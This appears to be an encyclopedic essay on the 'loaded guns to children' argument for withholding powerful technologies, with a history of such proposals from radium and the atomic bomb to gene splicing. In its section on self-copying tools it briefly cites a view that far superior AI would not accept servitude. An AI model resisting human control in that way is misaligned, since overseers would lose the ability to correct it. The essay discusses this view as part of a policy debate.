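# The "loaded guns to children" argument against powerful new technologies, and its limits

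## What the argument claims and what it takes for granted

Proponents of the "loaded guns to children" argument hold that humanity should not be given very powerful technologies because it is too immature to handle them, just as a small child is too immature to handle a loaded gun. People have applied the argument to nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and artificial intelligence (AI).

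The image comes in several versions. The philosopher Dan Lyons (1979), in *Are Luddites Confused?*, wrote of guns in the hands of children, and Nick Bostrom (2014) wrote of children with a bomb. Damon Isherwood, a blogger at The Times of Israel, speaks of giving an "ethical infant" god-like technology, drawing on the biologist E. O. Wilson's remark about humanity's "paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions, and god-like technology". Some people who build the technology share the worry. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described a turbulent "rite of passage" in a 2026 essay, which Gizmodo covered in *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be ‘Mature’ Enough for Advanced AI*. His company still develops AI, so one can evidently share the worry and reject the conclusion.

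### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The technology greatly enlarges the power to do harm.
2. The people who would receive it lack the judgement to use it well.
3. Someone is able to withhold it from them.
4. Withholding it does less harm than giving it.
5. Therefore, whoever is able to withhold it should do so.

The image of a child with a loaded gun makes the argument's claims about power and judgement vivid. Two other claims, that someone can withhold the technology and that withholding it does less harm, usually go unstated because they are obvious in a household. Most of the serious disagreement is about these unstated claims.

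The claim that new technologies enlarge the power to do harm has to be about scale, since almost any tool can hurt someone. Resilience's *Technology that empowers the individual can threaten all of us* (2021) concedes that society has not banned knives, which both cut food and kill people, but argues that one person can now do far more damage. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the claim most fully in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He observed that nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely held information. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require neither, so that knowledge alone would put accidents and abuses within the reach of individuals and small groups.

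The risk from a dangerous technology depends on how many people have it as well as on how much damage it can do. Suppose that a million people can each cause a catastrophe, and that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the same growing understanding gives people power both to improve the world and to damage it. Tools and knowledge that can serve both harmful and beneficial or protective ends are usually called dual use. Because of the beneficial uses, great destructive power does not by itself settle whether to withhold a technology. The worst case is what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a simple and easily executed method of causing immense destruction. Its benefits would have to be very large to count for much.

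Joy's remedy was relinquishment, which means giving up the development of a technology, or the pursuit of the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a reply from a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, objects that Joy's proposal would have to bind everyone in the world. The argument does need that, whereas a parent has to lock only one gun cabinet. Relinquishment does have precedents. In a report carried by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), Joy cites the US government's decision to abandon the development of biological weapons. But a government that gives up its own programme restrains only itself, which is easier than restraining everyone else.

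The argument claims that withholding a technology does less harm than providing it. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* (2026) denies this for superintelligence, meaning an artificial system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. It argues that such a system would bring unprecedented problem-solving power, and that abstaining from it risks as much devastation as building it. One can doubt that estimate, but the form of the objection is sound, because withholding a tool also harms the people it would have saved.

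### Luddites, old and new

Critics often call anyone who makes this argument a Luddite, which conflates several positions. Neo-Luddism is a general presumption that technological progress does more harm than good, which differs from opposition to one particular technology. Lyons made the same distinction but called the general position Luddism. Someone who thinks human judgement will always lag behind human power, whatever the invention, has a reason to be a neo-Luddite, but someone who thinks this only about engineered viruses does not.

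Writers often use "Luddite" more loosely. *Robot Wars*, Tom Lamont's 2024 feature in The Guardian Weekly, placed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, among a growing group of "neo-luddite" experts. But *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, endorses industrialisation and credits science and progress in general. It treats AI as an exception because developing it gambles with the whole species, which the page distinguishes from a person gambling with his own life. Joy also insisted that he was not a Luddite, and pointed to his career building computers.

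The historical Luddites fit neither description. They were English textile workers, named after a probably mythical apprentice called Ned Ludd, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, first around Nottingham and then in Yorkshire and Lancashire. They targeted particular machines. In the Midlands they wrecked the wide knitting frames on which employers made cheap, inferior lace, and in Yorkshire they wrecked the shearing frames and gig mills that threatened the jobs of men who finished woollen cloth by hand. Historical Blindness' *Raging Against the Machine* stresses that these were artisans who had long worked with the same technology on a smaller scale. They resented losing their autonomy and their work, and they resented the conditions in the new factories. Parliament responded in 1812 by making frame-breaking a capital crime, and the government sent more than 10,000 soldiers.

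The Luddites objected to how particular owners used particular machines. They did not think the knitting frame was too powerful for human beings, and they had no plan to keep it from everyone until humanity grew wiser. So neither their grievances nor their defeat is good evidence about whether the "loaded guns" argument is right.

### Carelessness, malice and the failure to act together

"Immature" can mean at least three things, and the image of the child runs them together.

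A child with a gun is mainly careless. The child doesn't understand what the gun does, or forgets, or shows off. Training, safety catches and time reduce carelessness, but it becomes a bigger problem when a technology is open to all. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* warns that if AI developers publish their work, the most careless person in the world will set the pace, because that person will always be the first to use a new design to the full.

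The image of loaded guns and children offers little guidance about malice, because parents who keep guns from small children do not suspect them of murderous intent. The same piece has a character named Dr. Amoral, who downloads a more scrupulous colleague's plans and switches the machine on. He understands the machine well, and more education would only make him more effective. Malice is also rare, which suggests screening out the few people who have it rather than withholding the tool from everyone.

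People may also be unable to act together. Two prudent, well-informed governments may both prefer a world in which nobody has the weapon, yet each builds it for fear that the other will. Making them wiser may do little, since they have no way to hold each other to an agreement. To fit this case, the analogy would need a roomful of children, each reaching for the gun because another might get it first.

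This last kind of immaturity, unlike carelessness or malice, weakens the argument's assumption that someone can withhold the technology. If humanity is dangerous because no common authority can restrain its members, it is doubtful that anyone can keep the technology from them. An advocate can answer this by finding a narrower means of control, such as a scarce material that a few governments hold, but has to show that it exists for the technology at issue.

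### What a comparison with a child can establish

In an argument from analogy, someone lists ways in which a disputed case resembles a familiar one and infers that the disputed case shares a further feature of the familiar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that such an inference can make a conclusion more probable or show that it deserves investigation, but cannot make it certain. Nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling good analogical arguments from bad ones.

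Counting similarities does not establish how strong an analogy is. Sharing a colour and sharing a length are relations with the same logical structure. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect line segments of the same length to do so, because the shared structure has nothing to do with flocking. Under stricter conditions proposed by the philosopher Mary Hesse and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the disputed case must not be known to lack an essential property of the familiar one. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the causal condition is somewhat too strict, since a strong correlation is sometimes enough, but the shared features must still be relevant to the inference.

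One can also treat the analogy as a deduction with a missing premise, a reading that the entry offers for one of Aristotle's forms of argument. The missing premise would be that whoever can keep a dangerous power from someone unfit to hold it should do so, provided that withholding it does less harm than giving it. Few people would reject that principle. The child then only illustrates it, and the argument depends on whether the particular technology meets its conditions.

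The conclusion that the gun should stay in the cabinet seems to depend on five features of the household case. Each gives us a question to ask about a technology.

The argument depends on there being someone who can act as the adult. A parent is wiser than the child and controls access to the gun. But the officials, scientists or companies that would withhold a technology are human beings with the same failings as the people they would keep it from, and they may keep it for themselves. The Future of Life Institute piece counts this among the reasons for openness, because owning the only existing AI could give someone too much power.

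The argument assumes that the child faces no threat that the gun would stop. That is true of most children with access to a gun, but if a wolf were at the door and no adult were home, it would be less clear whether the child should have one. A powerful technology might similarly protect people from a threat, such as a natural pandemic or another technology.

If others already have the technology, withholding it from one more person removes only a little of the danger and may leave that person defenceless against them. A policy that would have been sensible before the first copy existed may therefore be pointless after the hundredth.

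The argument assumes that a civilisation will mature as a child does, and that waiting helps. Parents can withhold things for a known period because children mature on a fairly reliable schedule, but a civilisation has no such schedule. Parents can also set tests. A teenager might have to ride a moped for a year without a crash before getting a car, and one could likewise insist that states make nuclear weapons safe before anyone builds the next dangerous technology. But if people learn to handle a technology only by using it, waiting teaches them rather little.

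Finally, the argument assumes that a technology, like a gun, does only what its holder makes it do. Joy mainly feared tools that copy themselves, so that one machine becomes many and gets out of control. The holder's maturity hardly matters with such a tool, because an adult could not hold it safely either. People disagree about whether advanced AI belongs in this class. One view, published in Quillette, is that it defies common sense to expect far superior intellects to accept servitude. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, sees the fundamental danger in the raw power that such systems would give people and in the lower barriers to making other dangerous technologies, so on his account the gun remains a reasonable comparison.

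### Weighing the two mistakes

The claim that withholding does less harm than giving compares two expected losses (losses weighted by their probability) over a fixed period, say ten years. Let *p* be the chance that the recipients misuse the tool in that time, and *H* the harm if they do. Let *q* be the chance of an outside threat, *L* the loss if it strikes people without the tool, *s* the share of that loss the tool prevents, and *B* all other benefit from having the tool.

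Withholding then costs *qL*, because the threat strikes at full strength. Giving costs *pH*, plus the part of the threat's damage that the tool does not prevent, *q*(1 − *s*)*L*, less the benefit *B*. Comparing the two and cancelling what they share, withholding is better when

*pH* > *qsL* + *B*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance of misuse with a harm of 100 and a 5% chance of an outside threat with a loss of 100, and that the tool would prevent half of that loss and have no other benefit. The left side is 0.02 × 100 = 2 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, so giving is slightly better. If the chance of misuse is 10%, the left side rises to 10 and withholding is much better. The two sides are equal when the chance of misuse is 2.5%. Setting *B* at zero favours withholding, however, and Joy himself thought the technologies he feared might treat or cure most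 diseases. Even at a 10% chance of misuse, giving would be better if *B* were above 7.5.

The argument depends on how people are likely to use the tool. People could use nearly anything well or badly, so the mere possibility of misuse is not enough. Lyons made this point against the idea that technology is neutral.

All of this assumes that withholding works. If it fails half the time, and failure means that the same people get the tool anyway, half of both the harm and the protection returns, and the advantage of withholding halves. At a 10% chance of misuse, it falls from 7.5 to 3.75, so withholding is still better unless the burden of enforcement exceeds that. But failure may be selective. A ban might stop everyone who would have used the tool for protection but only half of the misuse. Withholding is then better only when ½*pH* > *qsL* + *B*, and the break-even chance of misuse doubles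 to 5%. At a 10% chance of misuse, the ban is still better, by 5 to 2.5. At 4%, a ban that stopped all misuse would be better, by 4 to 2.5, but one that stopped only half would be worse, by 2 to 2.5. An advocate of withholding therefore needs to know who would evade the ban, as well as how many.

The method works less well when the harm is irreversible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom contrasts such terminal disasters with endurable ones, from which humanity could eventually recover. He counts even a conventional world war as endurable. An insurer can accept a bad year because losses average out over many years and many houses, but a terminal disaster leaves no later years to average over.

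There is also no record of past cases from which to estimate *p*. Bostrom replies that decisions must rest on the best current subjective estimate, whatever the objective chance turns out to be, and it is hard to see what else they could rest on. But the conclusion then depends heavily on that estimate. The philosopher Huw Price writes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before one can safely ignore it. In the example above, raising *H* from 100 to 10,000 lowers the break-even chance of misuse from 2.5% to 0.025%, and hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart for a technology that does not yet exist. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), a reply to Joy, calls it arrogant to suppose that human logic can anticipate such effects at all. If that is right, it undermines confident predictions of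 safety as much as Joy's predictions of disaster.

Price's rule also applies to the right side of the inequality. If the outside threat could also end humanity, *H* and *L* are equally large and cancel, and ordinary benefits become too small to matter. The choice then depends on whether *p*, the chance that the tool destroys everyone, is greater than *qs*, the chance that it saves everyone. A huge *H* does not settle the matter in favor of withholding the tool in this case, though advocates sometimes assume it does.

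Scientific American's *Our Ethics Must Catch Up with Our Increasingly Powerful Technology* uses people's order-of-magnitude guesses to estimate a nuclear risk of roughly 1% a year, or almost 10% over a decade. A yearly risk that looks tolerable may not be tolerable over a lifetime. The same is true of the risk of going without protection, so both risks have to be measured over the same period. The inequality also describes a single choice, which leaves out the value of being able to choose again. A parent who keeps the gun locked up this year can decide again next year, but a widely copied technology is very hard to take back. The value of keeping that choice open depends on the outside threat, since a terminal disaster during the wait would end the chance to reconsider.

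## Radium, the bomb and gene splicing: early calls to hold science back, 1905 to 1975

The worry that human power has outrun human judgement is older than the atomic bomb. Scientists, philosophers and clergymen voiced it repeatedly between 1905 and 1948, but hardly any concluded that a technology should be withheld. Most serious attempts to withhold one came after 1945, and their results were mixed.

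### Is mankind ready?

In his Nobel lecture, *Radioactive substances, especially radium*, Pierre Curie (1905) said that radium, which doctors were already using against lupus and cancer, could also injure people without warning. Someone who carried a little radium salt in a pocket for a few hours would feel nothing, but about fifteen days later the skin would redden and then develop a sore that was very difficult to heal. He thought that radium might become very dangerous in criminal hands, and he asked whether mankind was ready to profit from the secrets of nature. In the translation printed in Marie Curie's *Pierre Curie* (1923), he asks whether we are "sufficiently mature", which is very close to the language of the "loaded guns" argument.

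Curie answered that he, like Alfred Nobel, believed new discoveries would bring more good than harm. His example was Nobel's explosives, which had let people do wonderful work but were also a terrible means of destruction in the hands of the "great criminals" who lead peoples towards war. He gave no argument beyond this example, and he did not suggest restricting research on radium.

The First World War made that hope harder to hold. In a letter to his friend Heinrich Zangger, a professor of forensic medicine in Zurich, Einstein (1917) compared technological progress to "an axe in the hand of a pathological criminal". He wondered whether it would be good for the world if Europe wrecked itself totally, but he proposed nothing and asked Zangger to forgive his "wild ranting". Todayinsci's *Our exalted technological progress* dates the letter to 6 December 1917 and notes that Einstein had published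 a paper on the shape of aircraft wings the year before. His image differs from the child with a gun because there is no reason to expect a pathological criminal to become safer with age.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane rejected the charge that man with science is "like a baby armed with a box of matches" in *Daedalus, or, Science and the Future* (1923), a paper he read to a Cambridge society. He answered, roughly, that the danger itself would teach people. Idealists had urged for centuries that wars must cease, he argued, but people ignored them as long as they had any alternative. Then chemists and engineers made war so destructive that governments formed the League of Nations. He concluded that applied science tends to magnify injustices until ordinary people can no longer bear them and put a stop to them.

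He admitted that it might take another world war or two to convert the majority, and that there was a fair chance such a war would make world organisation impossible. Mankind would then probably have to wait a couple of thousand years for another opportunity, which he thought a negligible period to a student of geology.

If Haldane was right that people mature by handling dangerous power, withholding it would keep them from maturing. But his argument works only for disasters that people survive, which Bostrom calls endurable, and fails for terminal ones. Even for endurable disasters, the record is mixed. The League did not prevent the Second World War, and the United Nations, which governments founded after it, is far from the world state that Haldane thought might eventually emerge.

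Haldane also asked whether anyone could stop research. In 1923 he thought a sufficiently universal protest still could, because organised science was so recent and because medieval public opinion had once made research practically impossible. He did not expect such a protest. He thought capitalists would protect scientists because research made money, and rival nations would not give up its advantages. The Labour Party had also put support for research in its programme.

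The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied the following year in *Icarus, or, The Future of Science* (1924). He argued that science lets the holders of power carry out their purposes more fully, and that those purposes were then mainly evil. He compared people to dogs, which overeat because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce hunger to survive. People had similarly inherited instincts of power and rivalry, which industry gave them far more opportunity to indulge. Russell thought hatred between groups did most of the harm, so he was more concerned about nations than about careless individuals.

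Russell did not propose a ban either. He hoped for a world government, which he expected one group, perhaps the United States, to impose by force, and which would at first be cruel and despotic. He also imagined that an international secret society of physiologists could kidnap all the world's rulers on a given day and inject them with a substance that made people kind. But the physiologists would do this only if they were already kind. Otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. Any body that is supposed to act as the adult faces the same difficulty, because it would need good motives to begin with.

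### A ten-year holiday for the laboratories

In September 1927 the Bishop of Ripon, Edward Burroughs, proposed a halt while preaching in Leeds during the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He suggested that the sum of human happiness outside scientific circles might not fall if every physical and chemical laboratory closed for ten years and scientists put their energy into "the lost art of getting on together". According to *Bishop's Hint to Scientists* (1927), a newspaper report of the sermon, he added that people could get on very happily if aviation, wireless and television advanced no further.

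The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927) reports the Bishop's view that human nature could not yet safely use the enormous powers that science added year after year. It also mentions that he exempted all physiological research, which was presumably the work he thought most beneficial. He proposed a definite waiting period but did not explain who would close the laboratories, or how they would do it abroad.

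Most of the response was ridicule. TIME's *At Leeds* quotes the New York Times, which thought he could hardly have been serious, and the physicist Oliver Lodge, who said his grandmother had been alarmed by trains going 40 miles an hour. In *No Rest*, another newspaper report, the Association's president, Arthur Keith, complains of a "bitter attack". The physicist William Bragg made a better objection in 1936. *No Holiday for Science* quotes his address to the Royal Society, in which he said that such an "intellectual disarmament" would be too dangerous for any nation, and for the world as a whole, given the evils it still had to overcome. The first danger is that a country which stops alone becomes weaker than its rivals, and the second is that everyone would lose protection even if all countries stopped together.

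If every country had observed the holiday from 1927 to 1937, James Chadwick would not have discovered the neutron in 1932, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann would probably not have split uranium with neutrons in 1938. The atomic bomb might then have arrived well after the Second World War, which seems like a large benefit. But the holiday would probably also have stopped the German dye chemists who made Prontosil, an early and very effective antibacterial drug, despite the exemption for physiology. And if Britain alone had closed its laboratories, it would probably have faced the German air force in 1940 without radar, while Hahn and Strassmann continued their work in Berlin.

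Robert Millikan, an American physicist with a Nobel prize, dismissed the chemist Frederick Soddy's warnings about the energy locked inside atoms. In *Alleged Sins of Science*, Millikan (1930) wrote that people were highly unlikely ever to tap an appreciable amount of it, and he trusted that nature contained safeguards against human folly. The discovery of fission proved him wrong within nine years. Few people were better qualified to judge, so his mistake is a reason to be wary of confident assurances that a line of research cannot lead to anything dangerous.

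The pessimists were not reliably better at telling dangerous technologies from safe ones. In his 1932 presidential address to the British Association, the engineer Alfred Ewing said that man was "ethically unprepared" for the engineer's gifts. According to *Nature's Marvels* (1932), a newspaper report of the address, he thought it fortunate that the atom's energy was locked away, because releasing it would invite destruction by "any fool or knave". That warning was prescient, but he also called electrical communication an unqualified blessing that even the folly of nations could not pervert. Russell had already predicted that broadcasting would become a potent means of propaganda once people believed it was not one, and the Nazi government began using radio for propaganda in 1933.

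Ewing thought that nations would have to give up some sovereignty to keep the peace. He said he could not tell where to look for a remedy for the damage that machines did to work and employment. *The Contribution of Science to the Future* (1932), a Nature editorial for the same meeting, blamed the abuse of machinery and wanted scientific methods in finance and distribution, combined with a moral purpose. The Post's *Not Pessimistic* reports that the next president, the biochemist Frederick Gowland Hopkins, also replied to Ewing's pessimism.

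General Omar Bradley, then Chief of Staff of the US Army, gave the worry its most famous wording in an Armistice Day speech in Boston in 1948, when he spoke of "nuclear giants and ethical infants". He wanted humanity to mature ethically, but he did not want the United States to give up the bomb. In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet test, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which he then chaired, advised against renouncing the hydrogen bomb. The warning and the advice are consistent if another ethically immature country already has nuclear weapons.

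### Trying to keep the bomb from everyone

The earliest attempt to withhold nuclear weapons relied on secrecy. Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish their measurements of how many neutrons fission releases, since that number determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway that April. American physicists began to hold back their papers in 1940, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing in the journals. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

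In June 1945, a committee of seven scientists on the American bomb project in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, argued that secrecy could not last. The Franck Report said that scientists everywhere knew the basic facts, that the United States could not corner the world's uranium, and that Soviet physicists could retrace the American steps within a few years. The committee did not expect science to provide a defence against the bomb, as it often had against earlier weapons, so protection would have to come from an international agreement. The committee warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement required, and proposed instead demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries.

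Four senior physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, replied within days that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. The Soviet Union, helped by espionage, tested its own bomb four years later, so the committee's forecast was about right.

The most ambitious plan for withholding the bomb came in March 1946, from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, a public administrator. Oppenheimer, one of the consultants, contributed much of the reasoning. The plan started from a problem with inspection. If countries promised not to build bombs but kept running their own uranium mines and large reactors, inspectors would have to detect a small amount of material being diverted from a large, legal industry, and a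 country that broke its promise would already own most of what it needed.

The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, own every plant that enriched uranium or produced plutonium in quantity, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries could run less dangerous facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. Cheating would be much easier to recognise because inspectors would no longer have to work out what a national plutonium plant was for. Its existence would be a violation.

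The Authority would also distribute its plants among countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone else would be alerted, and its rivals could seize the plants on theirs. The consultants hoped this would give the world a year or so of warning before anyone had a usable stock of bombs.

This was a clever answer to the question of who could act as the adult. No country had to be wiser than the others, because all of them, including the United States, would give up the same activities. But it depended on bombs requiring a scarce material and very large plants. In his later "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if bombs had required neither.

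President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority and added swift punishment for violators, which no Security Council member could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that governments first outlaw the bomb and destroy existing stocks, and only then discuss controls. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not adopt them against Soviet opposition.

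The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and surrendered its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its bombs with no way to check that the Soviet Union was not building them. Whichever side moved first would be vulnerable during the transition, even if both preferred the final arrangement. The Soviet government also expected America's allies to outvote it in the Authority, and regarded the veto as its main protection at the United Nations. Stalin had already ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. He probably would not have stopped it under any version of the plan, and some historians doubt that Washington expected him to.

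Later, less ambitious efforts did better. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine are thought to have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, American security guarantees and the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium probably all helped. The treaty relies on the kind of inspection that the consultants of 1946 distrusted. But withholding weapons in this way leaves the most powerful governments armed, and they are not obviously the most mature.

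### Von Neumann on lions and lambs

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the bomb, drew a more general conclusion in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay published in Fortune in June 1955. He thought that industry had earlier been able to expand into new territory, which gave societies space and time to adjust, but that this room had run out. By the 1950s, the largest technologies affected the whole world, while the political units that had to manage them were as small and unstable as ever.

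He argued that banning the dangerous technologies would not help, because the techniques that create the danger are themselves useful, or so closely related to useful ones that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". The more useful a technique is, he thought, the more destabilising it can be. Governments had already tried to separate secret military science from open science, and in his experience the separation lasted perhaps five years. He expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to dissolve within a decade. He also did not think that an industrial civilisation would accept a general ban on invention unless the disasters it feared had already happened.

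His best example was control of the climate, which he thought might be feasible within a few decades. Someone could warm the planet by darkening the polar ice so that it absorbed more sunlight. This would help some countries and ruin others, so it could not be classified as either a tool or a weapon. He thought that progress could not be stopped and that no complete plan could guarantee safety. People could only make a long series of small, correct decisions, which would require patience, flexibility and intelligence.

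Ewing's mistake about radio fits this account well. But von Neumann moves rather quickly from claiming that a separation will not last to claiming that it is not worth making. Five or ten years may be enough to build a defence or negotiate a treaty. His argument is also stronger for knowledge than for materials. Physicists everywhere soon understood how a bomb works, but most governments still have no plutonium to make one.

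### A treaty against germ weapons and a pause in gene splicing

Biology provided two tests of von Neumann's view between 1969 and 1975. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, a decision Joy cites as a precedent for relinquishment. Nixon acted partly because the weapons had doubtful military value for a country with nuclear weapons, and partly because they could give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, committed its other members to give up these weapons too. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons.

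The negotiators could not ban dangerous germs outright because vaccine makers and doctors need to work with them, so the treaty prohibits biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether work with an agent is allowed therefore depends on its purpose, which is what inspectors find hardest to observe, and the treaty provides for no routine inspections.

The Soviet government, one of the three that held the treaty documents, broke the treaty almost at once. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik,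 one of its directors, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

This is the selective failure described earlier. The treaty probably still did some good, since it made germ weapons disreputable and most governments seem to have complied. But it did very little to stop the largest germ weapons programme in history, and for nearly two decades outsiders could not tell how badly it had failed.

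By the early 1970s biologists could splice genes, cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer genes. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses.

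As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced it with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to put off a few of the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared hazards failed to appear. By 1978 researchers had used gene splicing to make human insulin.

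Asilomar is the most successful case here, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on a few public funders, and no company or army would lose much by waiting several months. The scientists also withheld only particular experiments, for a short time, while they looked for a way to do them safely. They did not try to withhold gene splicing from mankind. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later thought the alarm had been a mistake. He may have been right about the hazard, but the pause let scientists find out with only a short delay to their work.

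The organisers were concerned with accidents and deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Meanwhile, Biopreparat was recruiting molecular biologists to use gene splicing on germs for war. A rule that works well for conscientious researchers who might be careless does not stop a hostile government.

### Did the bomb protect people?

Some strategists dispute that the world would have been better off without nuclear weapons. They argue that if two rivals can each absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker, for instance with missiles on hidden submarines, neither can gain by striking first. Even a small conventional war becomes dangerous, since it might escalate. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars but would now have to be to avert them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that a gradual spread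 of nuclear weapons might even be welcome for this reason.

This resembles Haldane's claim that people learn restraint from destructive power, except that here they are supposed to learn it from the threat alone. Some evidence supports this. The great powers fought two world wars in the thirty-one years before 1945 and have not fought a full-scale war with each other since. If nuclear weapons prevented even one such war, they may have saved tens of millions of lives, and the protection term *qsL* in the earlier inequality would be very large.

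But other things changed too. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War, and the two strongest powers' satisfaction with its outcome, would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons. Large wars are also rare and irregular, so long quiet periods occur by chance. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who analysed wars between states since 1823, estimated in 2018 that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from such a period.

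There is also a series of near misses:

- On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
- In November 1979 American warning centres saw what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system.
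- In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought that a real attack would involve far more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

In at least two of these cases, the outcome seems to have depended on the judgement of one person, who could easily have been off duty. That is a weakness even if defenders of deterrence may be right that the safeguards worked each time and that fear of retaliation made the officers careful.

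The absence of nuclear war since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949 is weaker evidence that the risk is low than it seems. Suppose the hazard rate *h*, the chance of catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet, is constant. The chance of surviving *n* years is then (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For the 77 years to 2026, that is about 93% if the hazard rate is 0.1% and about 46% if it is 1%. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the rate is 1%. The record does count heavily against a rate of 5%, which would have given only a 2% chance of surviving.

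The evidence may be weaker still if the catastrophe would have killed everyone. Extinction would leave nobody to look back, so anyone who examines the record will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the period was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes people underestimate such risks. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes their argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024).

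Suppose 1,000 planets have a hazard rate of 1% a year and another 1,000 have a rate of 0.1%. After 77 years, about 460 of the dangerous planets and 930 of the safe ones still have inhabitants, all of whom see an unbroken record of survival. People disagree about what those inhabitants can infer. One view is that they can learn nothing from the record, because any inhabitant was bound to see it. Another is that a surviving inhabitant is twice as likely to be on a safe planet, which brings back the two-to-one odds. Even on the second view, the evidence is too weak to distinguish a very safe world from a fairly dangerous one with much confidence. The problem applies only in part to the bomb, because a nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, but it applies fully to any technology that could kill everyone.

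Near misses are more informative, since people survive to study them. If each of the three incidents above had a 10% chance of becoming a nuclear war, they alone contributed an average risk of about 0.4% a year, or about 0.04% if the chance was 1%. Historians can narrow the range by finding out who had the authority to fire and what they believed at the time, but no one can measure the chance reliably, because none of the incidents became a war.

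## Dan Lyons and the neo-Luddites, 1979 to 1996

In 1979 the philosopher Dan Lyons turned the worry about human immaturity into a general case against technical progress. He wanted to show that a standing presumption against such progress deserves serious debate, though he did not claim to prove that it is bad for people. The abstract of *Are Luddites Confused?* gives his main reason: "'Superhuman' powers go sour with merely human wisdom".

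He counted any set of techniques as technology if it let people change the world suddenly and dramatically to achieve a definite goal. If poets could do this better than engineers, for instance by spreading a new religion, he would have worried more about poetry.

Lyons argued that people will probably misuse great power because they lack the wisdom to use it well. He also argued that large innovations do more harm than good through their side effects, even when everyone means well. The comparison with a child supports the argument about misuse much better than the argument about side effects.

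### Judging a power by its likely use

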